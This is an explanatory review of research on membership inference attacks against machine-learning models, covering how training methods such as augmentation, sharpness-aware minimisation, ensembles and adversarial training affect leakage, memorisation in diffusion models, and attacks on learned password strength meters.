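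Training on more examples per class doesn't guarantee lower leakage. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had about 2,500 training images per class and their ImageNet models about 500, yet the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false-positive rates. The images, architectures and training methods also differed, so the number of examples per class is most useful for comparing similar models trained on similar data.

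Wrong labels can make both accuracy and privacy worse. When Chen and colleagues randomly changed 10% of CIFAR-100's training labels, the accuracy of the same attack rose from 82% to 87%. Memorising such labels usually doesn't help a network classify new images.

### Did the model leak less, or did the attack get worse?

All these comparisons measure leakage by how well an attack succeeds. If a change in training makes an attack less suited to the model, the model will look more private than it is. This is a particular concern for augmentation, because LiRA needs reference models that behave like the target.

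Rahmani and colleagues trained reference models both with and without the target's augmentation. For a target trained with CIFAR-Policy, using the same augmentation for the reference models made the attack up to five times as successful. An attacker who didn't know the target's augmentation would have seriously underestimated the leakage.

Matching the augmentation made the attack less successful against the target trained with all the techniques. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that so much random alteration makes the target's training hard to reproduce and hides which images are naturally easy or difficult. They conclude that knowing the training recipe doesn't help an attacker against such a model.

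Their result supports that conclusion for this version of LiRA, but not for attacks in general. An attacker who knows the recipe can always ignore it and train unmatched reference models, so knowing it can't make the best possible attack worse. Matching made LiRA worse, which suggests that LiRA was not using the information well. The 0.18% figure is therefore only a lower bound. The remaining gap of 5.8 points still guarantees a membership advantage of at least 0.058, by Yeom and colleagues' theorem.

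The choice of queries also affects how many members an attack finds. Carlini and colleagues found 5.6% of members when they queried the target model with only the original image, and 8.4% when they added shifted and mirrored copies like those it was trained on. Of the 162 possible copies, 18 were enough to get the full benefit. When a model is trained with many kinds of alteration, each image has far more possible versions, so it is harder to choose queries that match the ones used in training.

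The direction of the augmentation result holds in more accurate classifiers. Jebreel and Sánchez began with a CIFAR-10 network trained with cropping and mirroring. Its test accuracy was 93.0%, and LiRA's true-positive rate against it was 8.5%. When they added rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, accuracy rose slightly to 93.7% and the true-positive rate fell to 1.9%. An even heavier combination reduced the rate to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 91.3%.

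These results also suggest that Rahmani and colleagues' augmented networks were unusually hard to attack. With cropping and mirroring, their network had a training accuracy of 93% and a test accuracy of 82%, and LiRA found 0.33% of members. Carlini and colleagues used similar augmentation on a network with 100% training accuracy and about 92% test accuracy, and found 8.4% of members. The architectures and attack details differed, but some of the gap is probably because Rahmani's network did not fit all its training data. Augmentation may protect less when developers train a model until it fits nearly all its data.

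Newer attacks are another reason to treat low LiRA scores with caution. LiRA trains its reference models independently of the target. Du, Chen and colleagues (*Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, 2025) instead train a few models to imitate the target's behaviour. Their attack substantially outperformed earlier ones in a range of settings, with less than 5% of the computation. If this kind of attack works equally well on heavily augmented models, some of the apparent privacy benefit of augmentation could disappear.

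Chen and colleagues give an example where LiRA almost completely missed leakage that a simpler attack detected. They trained a CIFAR-100 network with DP-SGD, which limits each record's effect on an update and adds noise, and is the usual way to train neural networks with differential privacy. LiRA was right only 52% of the time, close to guessing. The simpler attack, which scored the model's predictions and set a separate threshold for each class, was right 70% of the time.

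This doesn't show that simple attacks are generally better than LiRA. Chen and colleagues used five reference models, while Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64. Even on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, Chen and colleagues' version identified only 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 27.6% for Carlini and colleagues' version with 256 reference models. Chen and colleagues also chose thresholds using the true membership labels, which an auditor would have but a real attacker wouldn't. Their result is a reason not to rely on one attack, especially with few reference models.

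### Errors that make leakage look higher

The evaluation procedure can also exaggerate leakage. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) identify one cause in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. Reference models are usually each trained on a random half of a fixed pool, so any two training sets share about half their records. The models therefore differ less than they would if each had trained on fresh data, which makes the scores for members and non-members look more distinct than they should.

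If $N$ is the size of each training set and $N_+$ the size of the pool, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of records shrinks by a factor of roughly

$$1 - \frac{N}{N_+}$$

When each model uses half the pool, this factor is 0.5. If all the variation comes from the choice of records, the distance between the average member and non-member scores, measured in standard deviations, is overestimated by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For a record with a true AUC of 0.84, the estimate would be 0.92. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the bias in experiments on census data and medical images, and found that it grew as the training sets took up more of the pool.

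Carlini et al. and Rahmani et al. both trained on half of a fixed pool, so the bias probably affects their figures. But it can't explain a hundredfold difference between models. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for members and non-members, the bias can raise a record's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives at most about threefold.

The bias could still distort comparisons between training methods, because it doesn't affect variation from other sources, such as random starting weights. If half of the true variance comes from these sources, the separation is too large by a factor of 1.15 instead of 1.41. Augmentation adds randomness of this kind, so the bias may inflate measured leakage more for unaugmented models and make augmentation look somewhat more protective than it is.

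Another problem arises when researchers combine the scores for many records and apply a single threshold to all of them. If the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%, the rate may be much higher for some records and almost zero for others. Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can change which training method appears more private. In their experiments, the combined estimate was higher than the average of separate estimates for each record, which they calculated using 4,096 reference models.

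They propose rescaling each record's score before combining them:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average non-member score}}{\text{standard deviation of non-member scores}}$$

The average and standard deviation come from models that didn't train on that record. If the scores are roughly normal, every record then has the same false-positive rate at a given threshold. (If membership lowers a record's score, its sign is also reversed.) With this correction, 64 reference models gave estimates close to those from 4,096.

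Even a carefully measured average can greatly understate the risk to the most exposed records. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) in which an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate found 4% of members on average, but identified the most exposed records 99.9% of the time.

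## Training methods that raise accuracy, and what they do to leakage

When two models differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which difference made one leak more. Changing one part of training and keeping the rest fixed is a more direct test of how that part affects accuracy and leakage. Several changes that developers make to raise held-out accuracy also make training records easier to identify, sometimes while the generalisation gap shrinks.

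### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small batches of training records. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) looks for weights that have a low loss and whose close neighbours have a low loss too. If $L(w)$ is the training loss with weights $w$, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(w + v)$$

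where $v$ is a small change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. SGD may settle at the bottom of a narrow ravine in the loss, while SAM favours a broad valley. Each training step has three parts:

1. Find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the weights a distance $\rho$ that way.
2. Work out from this worse position how to reduce the loss.
3. Return to the original weights and apply that adjustment.

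Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) usually improves test accuracy. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested how it affects privacy in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*. They trained 256 models with each method, each on a random half of the data, then attacked one model with LiRA, using the others as reference models. The last two columns give the share of members (training examples) that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

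| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD (%) | Test accuracy, SAM (%) | Members found, SGD (%) | Members found, SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 76.5 | 77.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Texas-100 (hospital records) | 46.9 | 49.2 | 6.9 | 8.2 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM cut test errors by about a tenth but increased the number of members LiRA found by about 40%. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA would find about 3,125 members instead of 2,200, with 25 false alarms in both cases. A second attack that uses reference models also found more members under SAM on every dataset except Texas-100, where its true-positive rate fell from 2.9% to 2.8%.

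Kim and colleagues found this surprising, partly because they read Yeom and colleagues' theorem as an upper bound on leakage, when it is a lower bound.

They also built an optimiser that steers training towards sharp minima, the reverse of what SAM does. On CIFAR-100, it cut the accuracy of a simple confidence attack from 77.2% to 59.7%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.1%. Sharpness may not fully explain the lower leakage, because the network probably left some training images unfitted, and that alone would reduce leakage. If it had fitted every training image, an attacker could have reached 62% by calling each correctly classified image a member, yet none of the four attacks exceeded 60%.

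### Two explanations for SAM's extra leakage

The first explanation is that SAM learns more from rare but valid kinds of image. Kim and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for SAM on CIFAR-100 and compared them with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for SGD. Fewer images had scores near zero under SAM. The extra memorisation was spread across the range of scores, not concentrated near 1, where Kim and colleagues expect to find images that are mostly noise. In the tiger class, SAM memorised more of the clear but unusual photographs, such as tigers in water and close-ups of heads.

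They then sorted the test images into five groups by how many training images influenced the prediction. A network's prediction for an ordinary yellow tiger depends slightly on many training images, while its prediction for a white tiger may depend heavily on one or two. SAM's gain in accuracy came mostly from the group whose predictions relied on the fewest training images. On the most typical images, SGD was very slightly more accurate.

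Feldman's long-tail theory would predict this if SAM is better at learning the tail. But some test images in the least typical group had near-duplicates in the training set, so part of the gain may come from recognising repeated photographs. The comparison also uses older published scores as the baseline for new SAM models, so differences in training other than the optimiser could have affected the results.

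The second explanation is that SGD produced more extremely confident predictions than SAM did on images outside the training set. An attacker who treats high confidence as a sign of membership will wrongly flag these images, which makes the real members somewhat harder to identify.

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with far more features than records. With or without a small penalty that imitates SAM, the model fits every training value exactly, so its outputs on training records are the same in both cases. Its outputs on new records follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the penalty makes that distribution narrower.

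Suppose the outputs on members have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty reduces the standard deviation on new records from 0.5 to 0.4. The attacker flags any output whose distance from zero exceeds a cut-off. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the cut-off must be about 1.65 without the penalty and 1.32 with it. The attacker therefore flags 19% of members instead of 10%, although the outputs on members have not changed.

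The proof holds whether or not the narrower spread makes predictions more accurate, so it can explain the extra leakage but not the extra accuracy. Learning more from rare images could explain both. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

### A study that found a better balance

Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*. They report that sharpness-aware training improves the balance between accuracy and privacy, but they base this on networks trained with differential privacy, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

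They added six techniques to a basic classifier one after another, with sharpness-aware training last. The table shows what the last step changed.

| Training | Test accuracy before and after (%) | Attack AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.6 → 92.3 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 90.4 → 91.1 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, differentially private ($\varepsilon = 8$) | 79.1 → 81.1 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
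| CIFAR-100, differentially private ($\varepsilon = 8$) | 83.1 → 83.8 | 0.55 → 0.56 |

Without differential privacy, leakage on CIFAR-10 rose in both studies. LiRA's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.76 in the SAM study, a slightly larger increase than in the other study. With differential privacy, sharpness-aware training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by two points under the same formal guarantee. It used a modified version of SAM that reuses information from the previous step, because processing each batch twice would double the privacy loss.

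The unchanged AUC is weaker evidence. Hassanpour and colleagues used simpler attacks than LiRA, and the strongest of them usually relied on a single reference model. AUC could also stay the same even if an attacker could identify more people with few false alarms. For CIFAR-100, the researchers started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, and they stopped ordinary training early to prevent overfitting. Both choices could have left less for SAM to change.

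Their other results show more clearly that the gap and leakage can move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10 without differential privacy, the six techniques together raised test accuracy from 71.1% to 92.3% and narrowed the gap from 1.4 points to 0.3, but the attack's AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.65. The largest increase in AUC, from 0.54 to 0.67, came when they added weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points in that step, and the gap hardly changed. The same technique raised the AUC only from 0.55 to 0.58 when it was added to the basic classifier on its own, so its effect depends on the rest of the training recipe.

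### Averaging several networks

A *deep ensemble* averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. This usually improves accuracy because the networks make different mistakes. However, *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) found that disagreement among the networks also exposes training records.

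An attacker can tell from an ensemble's average how many of its networks agreed, and networks agree more often on images they all trained on. Suppose each of ten networks gives the correct label a probability of 95% when it is right and 5% when it is wrong. If all ten are right about a training image but only seven are right about an unseen one, the averages are 95% and 68%. An attacker who could query only one network would see 95% on the unseen image seven times out of ten, and in those cases could not tell it from a training image.

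Rezaei and colleagues checked this by grouping images according to how many of the ten networks classified them correctly. Within most groups, training and test images had almost the same average confidence. The averages differed when they combined the groups, because all ten networks classified a larger share of the training images correctly.

Replacing a small network with an ensemble of ten raised an attack's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 0.78% to 6.56% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.54% to 5.10% on CIFAR-100. In several experiments, the ensemble had a smaller generalisation gap than a single network, yet confidence-based attacks worked better against it. On datasets where the networks rarely disagreed, such as MNIST, averaging their outputs didn't change accuracy or leakage much.

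Much of this leakage comes from how the ensemble reports its confidence. Rezaei and colleagues kept the ensemble's chosen label but reported the confidence of a single network, the most confident one that agreed with the label. Accuracy stayed the same, and the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.56% to 0.19%. The networks had not changed, so anyone with all ten could compute the average and recover the signal.

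Attacks that don't use confidence can give a different result. One attack adds noise to an image many times and counts how often the predicted label changes. This attack often became less successful as the ensemble grew, because ensembles are more stable under noise.

### Label smoothing and single augmentations

Training normally pushes a classifier to assign a probability of 100% to the correct label. *Label smoothing* takes part of that probability and spreads it evenly across all the labels, including the correct one. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the target is 91% for the correct label and 1% for each of the others. Developers use it to discourage overconfidence and improve accuracy.

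Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested seven techniques of this kind on three image classification tasks. They found that label smoothing consistently made membership inference more successful. One possible reason, similar to the second explanation for SAM, is that a network trained without smoothing may give both training images and easy new images a probability close to 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart. With smoothing, it learns to give training images probabilities close to 91%, while the probabilities for new images may differ from that value by varying amounts.

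The effect of label smoothing on leakage may depend on the attack. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) reports that label smoothing raised the accuracy of a simple attack on every dataset tested. In another comparison, however, the effect varied across datasets, and the paper rejects the claim that label smoothing always increases exposure.

The evidence on augmentation is also mixed. Kaya and Dumitras found that augmentation chosen to maximise accuracy did not reduce leakage, and that augmentation strong enough to protect training records lowered accuracy. By their measure, which compares how techniques rank records by loss, strong augmentation had much the same effect as shorter training. Later experiments with LiRA, such as those of Jebreel and Sánchez, were more favourable to augmentation.

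The type of augmentation may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* found that attack success changed little with cutout, random colour changes, added noise, or mixup, which blends pairs of images. Randomly giving some training images wrong labels did reduce attack success, as did distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

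Another reason is that some attacks query only the original image. Carlini and colleagues found more members when they also queried altered copies. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that augmentation improved the test accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on 2,500 images. It also weakened attacks based on the model's confidence in the original image, but strengthened an attack that queried altered copies. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* introduced an attack that treats all the copies of an image as one set. This attack was right 70.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier attack.

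### More parameters

Modern networks often have more weights than training records, and making them even larger can improve their accuracy. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) derives how this affects leakage in linear regression. The model is trained on $n$ records with $D$ features each and uses $p$ of those features, where $p$ is greater than $n$. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the model uses the set with the smallest norm.

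Their attacker sees a record's features and the model's prediction, but not the true value. (With the true value the attack would be trivial, as Aubinais and colleagues showed.) The prediction for a training record equals its recorded value, so its variance doesn't depend on $p$. For a new record of typical size, the variance of the prediction is approximately

$$\frac{n}{D} + \frac{n\,(1 + \sigma^2 - p/D)}{p - n - 1}$$

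where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and the true signal has a variance of 1. As $p$ grows, predictions for new records shrink towards zero while those for training records remain widely spread. Once $p$ is more than about twice $n$, the two groups become steadily easier to tell apart.

With 400 records, 20,000 available features and $\sigma = 1$, predictions for training records have a variance of 2. The formula then gives the following values.

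| Parameters used | Variance of predictions on new records | Advantage of the best attack | Mean squared error on new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.98 | about 0 | 3.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 2.0 |

Error falls as leakage rises, but the largest model's error of 2.0 is no better than that of a model that always predicts zero. With so few records for so many features, it has learned almost nothing useful about new data, yet it still exposes the records it trained on. The example shows how extra parameters can reveal membership, but it is weak evidence of a trade-off in models that predict well. Tan and colleagues found the same rise in leakage in experiments with three more complex kinds of model.

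Regularisation doesn't always reduce leakage. In the same linear setting, they prove that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes the best attack more successful when there are many more parameters than records. Long and colleagues had found that a similar penalty protected most of the exposed MNIST records, so the effect depends on the model and data.

*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference Through Regularization* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, found that larger classifiers were generally more accurate but less private when trained without regularisation. But with enough regularisation, such as stopping training early, a larger network could be both more accurate and harder to attack than a smaller one. A comparison of large and small networks can therefore show a trade-off or not, depending on whether the researcher also adjusts the regularisation.

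### Adversarial training

Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial training* guards against this by training on the most damaging small change to each input:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|u_i\| \le r} \ell\big(f_w(x_i + u_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the change to input $x_i$, $r$ limits its size, and $\ell$ is the loss. The formula resembles SAM's but alters the inputs instead of the weights. Training with it also has a different purpose, and often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

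Adversarial training can also increase leakage. The network learns to give a stable answer in a small region around each training image, but this stability only partly carries over to new images. An attacker can therefore guess that an image was in the training set if the network is unusually stable or confident on it. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that membership inference was consistently more accurate against the adversarially trained ones. Song, Shokri and Mittal had reported the same pattern in 2019 for several methods of making networks robust.

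But this increase isn't inevitable. Hayes proves that, for a linear classifier and two classes of normally distributed data, adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap between training and test loss, depending on the size of the permitted changes and the number of training records. He found that both factors also mattered on real images. His analysis uses the average loss gap to measure privacy, so a narrower gap doesn't rule out greater exposure for a few unusual records.

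Where adversarial training does increase leakage, it can make accuracy and privacy worse together, as wrong labels can.

### Two training times in diffusion models

A *diffusion model* generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. A network learns to do this by predicting the noise that has been added to real images. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so something must stop useful models from reaching that point.

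Training time is one answer, according to Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks on small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces, varying the number of photographs from 128 to 32,768. During training, they regularly generated 10,000 images and measured two things:

- **Quality**, by comparing the overall statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs that the network had not seen.
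- **Memorisation**, by counting a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

In a network with four million parameters, quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per photograph. If $n$ is the number of photographs, stopping gives good images without copies when

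$$100{,}000 \ <\ \text{training steps} \ <\ 300\,n$$

With 200 training photographs, the model starts copying them at about 60,000 steps, before its images are good, so no stopping point gives good images without copying. With roughly 330, copying starts at the same time as the images become good. With 1,000, stopping between 100,000 and 300,000 steps gives good images without copying, and with 10,000, that window extends to about three million steps.

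Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger datasets delayed copying even when every photograph was used at every training step. Each photograph had then been repeated the same number of times at any given point in training, whatever the size of the dataset. This ruled out the explanation that copying is delayed because the network trains on each photograph less often when there are more of them.

Their explanation is that networks learn smooth patterns before sharp ones. The smooth patterns describe faces in general and are nearly the same for any large sample. The sharp patterns pull generated images towards individual training photographs, and take longer to learn as the dataset grows. They derive the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns.

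Doubling the network's width halved the times for both stages, so the minimum number of photographs for a safe window stayed about the same for networks of 1 to 16 million parameters. With enough data for a given network, copying would never start, because the network would have too few parameters to store the individual photographs.

Stopping early did not lower measured image quality here, but it made Rahmani and colleagues' image classifier much less accurate. The different measurements may partly explain this. A model might fail to learn a few rare kinds of face without changing overall image statistics much, whereas every rare image a classifier gets wrong lowers its accuracy.

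A model that produces no copies may still be open to membership inference. The loss on training photographs fell below the loss on new ones some time before copies appeared, and an attacker could use that difference. To limit membership inference too, a developer would have to stop training earlier in the window, while the two losses are still close. The step counts apply only to this set-up. In tests on artificial data with Adam, the optimiser that most diffusion models use, the model reached both stages after far fewer steps.

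### The methods compared

The table gives the usual direction of each effect in these studies. For diffusion models, image quality takes the place of accuracy.

| Method | Held-out accuracy | Generalisation gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Higher | Slightly smaller | Higher |
| Sharpness-aware training with differential privacy | Higher | Slightly smaller | About the same on simple attacks |
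| Ensemble with averaged confidence | Higher when the networks disagree | Often smaller | Higher for confidence attacks, often lower for noise-based ones |
| Label smoothing | Often higher | Varies | Usually higher, but mixed in one study |
| Single augmentations | Often higher | Often smaller | Depends on the type and on the attack |
| More parameters, little regularisation | Often higher | Often smaller | Higher |
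| More parameters, well-chosen regularisation | Higher | Varies | Can be lower |
| Adversarial training | Often lower | Usually larger, sometimes smaller | Usually higher, sometimes lower |
| Diffusion model stopped between the two times | No measured loss of quality | Small, but grows before copying starts | Few or no copies, but membership may still leak |

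## Password strength meters

A password strength meter scores a new password as someone types it. Older meters follow fixed rules, such as awarding points for length or a capital letter. Learned meters train on real passwords, usually from leaks, and estimate how likely people are to choose the new password. An attacker trying to break into as many accounts as possible guesses the likeliest passwords first, so a likely password is a weak one. *Adaptive Password-Strength Meters from Markov Models* (Castelluccia, Dürmuth and Perito, 2012) defines the ideal score of a password $x$ as $-\log_2 P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the probability that someone chooses it. A password that one person in 1,024 chooses scores 10 bits.

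Password habits differ between sites. The password "rockyou" was among the ten most common on RockYou, a website that lost 32.6 million passwords in a 2009 breach, but it is a poor guess elsewhere. When Castelluccia and colleagues trained and tested a meter on the same site's passwords, its ranking of passwords had a correlation of 0.55 with the ideal ranking. When they trained on RockYou and tested on another site, PhpBB, the correlation was 0.27. The 0.55 isn't a held-out score. The difference still gives a site reason to train a meter on its own users' passwords, even though those are the data it most needs to keep secret.

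Some meters run on the user's device, where an attacker can download the model and query it as often as they like. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *No Single Silver Bullet*, list most learned meters as running on a server. The models take up between 20 and 200 megabytes, and they list only the smallest as also running on users' devices. To query the others, an attacker would usually have to steal the model or go through a server that limits queries. Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *On the Account Security Risks Posed by Password Strength Meters*, instead assume that an attacker can download any meter and query it without limit.

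### Three kinds of model

A *Markov model* predicts each character from the few before it. It counts how often each sequence of $n$ characters, called an *n-gram*, appears in the training passwords, and scores a password $c_1 \dots c_m$ as

$$P(c_1 \dots c_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(c_i \mid c_{i-n+1} \dots c_{i-1})$$

In RockYou, the letter "o" follows "assw" 97% of the time. Castelluccia and colleagues' model, which used sequences of five characters, gave "password" a probability of 0.0016, close to its real frequency of 0.0018.

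A *probabilistic grammar* splits each password into chunks. It learns how common each template is, and how common each chunk is within its slot. For "word123", the score is

$$P(\text{4 letters, 3 digits}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{4 letters}) \times P(\text{123} \mid \text{3 digits})$$

*Neural meters* also predict characters, but store what they learn in a network's weights instead of a table of counts. FLA predicts each character from those before it, while IPPSM uses the characters on both sides.

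Grammars are especially prone to overfitting their training passwords, because a chunk can be a whole password. Suppose one person's password is an eight-letter nonsense word. The simplest kind of grammar stores it as an eight-letter chunk and gives it a small positive probability, but gives zero to every eight-letter string that wasn't in the training data. Anyone who tries the nonsense word and gets a positive score can therefore tell that it was in the training data. A Markov model with short sequences gives some probability to any string made of familiar fragments, so a positive score is much weaker evidence that the string was in the training data.

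Long sequences remove this advantage. Xu and colleagues trained meters on RockYou, listed the ten million most likely passwords under each, and counted how many were in the training set. The share was 16% for a Markov model with four-character sequences, 43% with six and 97% with eight. It was 63% for V4.1_PCFG, an established grammar, and 28% for FLA. RockYou contains about 14.3 million distinct passwords, so the eight-character model's list included roughly two thirds of them.

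### Attacking eight meters

Xu and colleagues attacked eight learned meters trained on RockYou. They gave the attacker one of two other leaks: XATO, which combines several breaches of English-language sites, or 178, from a Chinese gaming site. The attack works as follows:

1. Split the attacker's own passwords into two halves and train a reference model of the same design on one half.
2. Score both halves with the reference model, and find the probability above which, say, 80% of the passwords are ones it trained on.
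3. Score the attacker's passwords with the target meter, and flag those above the same threshold as RockYou passwords.

This is a version of the simple loss threshold described earlier, since a high probability means a low loss. The attacker can only recognise passwords they already have or can generate.

The study measures success by the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the true-positive rate, here called *recall* and counted only over the training passwords in the attacker's collection:

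$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With 90% precision and 50% recall, for example, F1 is 0.64. If half of the attacker's passwords are members, guessing that all of them are gives an F1 of 0.67.

For accuracy, Xu and colleagues used a weighted rank correlation that Golla and Dürmuth (2018) recommended in *On the Accuracy of Password Strength Meters*. It compares the meter's ranking of passwords, $y$, with their ranking by frequency in a test leak, $x$, and gives each password a weight $w$ equal to its frequency:

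$$\frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \ \sum_i w_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the results for XATO. The last column shows how many training passwords the attacker recovered when 90% of the flags were correct.

| Meter | Kind of model | Accuracy | Attack F1 | Passwords recovered |
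|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyPSM | Grammar | 0.935 | 0.780 | 268,678 |
| Backoff | Markov | 0.871 | 0.908 | 427,142 |
| FLA | Neural | 0.863 | 0.905 | 104,998 |
| CKL_PSM | Grammar | 0.854 | 0.944 | 405,564 |
| AdaptivePSM | Markov with noise | 0.853 | 0.895 | 248,955 |
| V4.1_PCFG | Grammar | 0.839 | 0.982 | 556,154 |
| 4-gram | Markov | 0.763 | 0.934 | 292,865 |
| IPPSM | Neural | 0.019 | 0.869 | 76,647 |

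On both XATO and 178, FuzzyPSM was the most accurate meter and the attack on it had the lowest F1. IPPSM's password ranking was almost unrelated to the real one, yet the attack on it had a higher F1 than the attack on FuzzyPSM. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between accuracy and security. They argue that accuracy depends on how well a meter ranks passwords in general, while leakage comes from fitting the training passwords too closely.

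The rest of the table supports a weaker version of this conclusion. Across the eight meters, the rank correlation is −0.24 between accuracy and F1, and 0.19 between accuracy and passwords recovered. With so few meters, neither figure is evidence of a trend.

### Why a good meter can forget rare passwords

Feldman's argument for memorisation is weaker for password meters. A meter that has not memorised a rare password will rate it as strong, which is usually correct, whereas an image classifier that has not memorised a rare bird will mislabel the next one. The accuracy measure also gives rare passwords little weight. Castelluccia and colleagues found that a Markov meter trained on 100,000 passwords could tell weak ones from strong ones with 90.3% accuracy, and that training on 32 million raised this only to 93.4%. They suggest that the model quickly learns the common sequences, and that the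 many uncommon ones add little.

FuzzyPSM's design may also help. *fuzzyPSM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2016) bases the meter on people's habit of reusing old passwords with small changes. The meter takes its base words from one password leak and learns from a second how people alter and combine them. Xu and colleagues used PhpBB passwords as the base words, which reduced the need to store RockYou passwords whole.

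But this may only move the exposure to other people. Only identifying a RockYou password counted as a successful attack, so the results don't show how much FuzzyPSM reveals about the PhpBB users who supplied its base words. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso, 2023) has a similar problem. It uses email addresses to adapt a meter to a site, and an attack could tell with 62% accuracy whether a given address had been used.

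FuzzyPSM's accuracy also depends on the kind of attacker the meter is meant to guard against. Wang, Shan and colleagues found it the best of 12 meters for online guessing, where a site allows perhaps 10,000 attempts and popular passwords matter most. Other meters did better for offline guessing, where an attacker with a stolen password file can make billions of attempts. (Ding Wang helped design FuzzyPSM, but Xu and colleagues, who did not, also ranked it first by the online measure.)

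### How much of the F1 score is popularity?

The ranking by leakage changes when we count confident identifications instead of using F1. At 90% precision, IPPSM leaked the fewest passwords, while three meters leaked less than FuzzyPSM and four leaked more. The same was true when the attacker started with the Chinese passwords, although the counts were much lower, at about 1,000 for IPPSM and 41,000 for FuzzyPSM. V4.1_PCFG leaked the most in both cases.

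The F1 score also depends on the choice of attack. Xu and colleagues also trained neural networks to recognise members from a meter's scores. On XATO, the best of these networks had an F1 of only 0.23 against FLA, compared with 0.905 in the main results. They don't say which attack settings produced the main F1 scores, so small differences between meters in those scores mean little.

A more serious problem is that any accurate meter gives a popular password a high score, whether or not it trained on that password. Popular passwords are also more likely to appear in any large leak, so someone who flagged the most popular XATO passwords as RockYou passwords would often be right without using a meter. The membership game requires members and non-members to come from the same population, but they don't in this test, because the members are passwords common enough to appear in two separate leaks.

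This kind of success reveals little about any individual user. Roughly 59,000 RockYou accounts used "password", a frequency of 0.0018. Removing one of them from the training set would hardly change the meter, and anyone would expect the password to be there. A better test would compare the target with a meter of the same design trained without RockYou, and count only what the target reveals that the other meter does not.

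Xu and colleagues broke down their results by how often each password occurred. With the XATO attacker, the stolen rate for AdaptivePSM rose from 8% for passwords that occurred at most ten times to 99% for those that occurred more than 1,000 times. In the rarest group, FuzzyPSM had the highest stolen rate of any meter, at 72%, even though it had the lowest F1 overall. It is unclear whether these rates are the share of training passwords that the attack found or the share of its flags that were correct. If they are the share of training passwords found, FuzzyPSM protects rare passwords badly.

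All the target meters were trained only on RockYou, a limitation Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A leak from a site with strict password rules would contain fewer very common passwords, and the meters might rank differently on it.

### What attackers gain from the recovered passwords

Knowing that a password was in the training set doesn't show whose it was, but Xu and colleagues propose a less direct use for this knowledge. If a site's meter rejects passwords it considers weak, an attacker can skip those and use a limited number of guesses on others.

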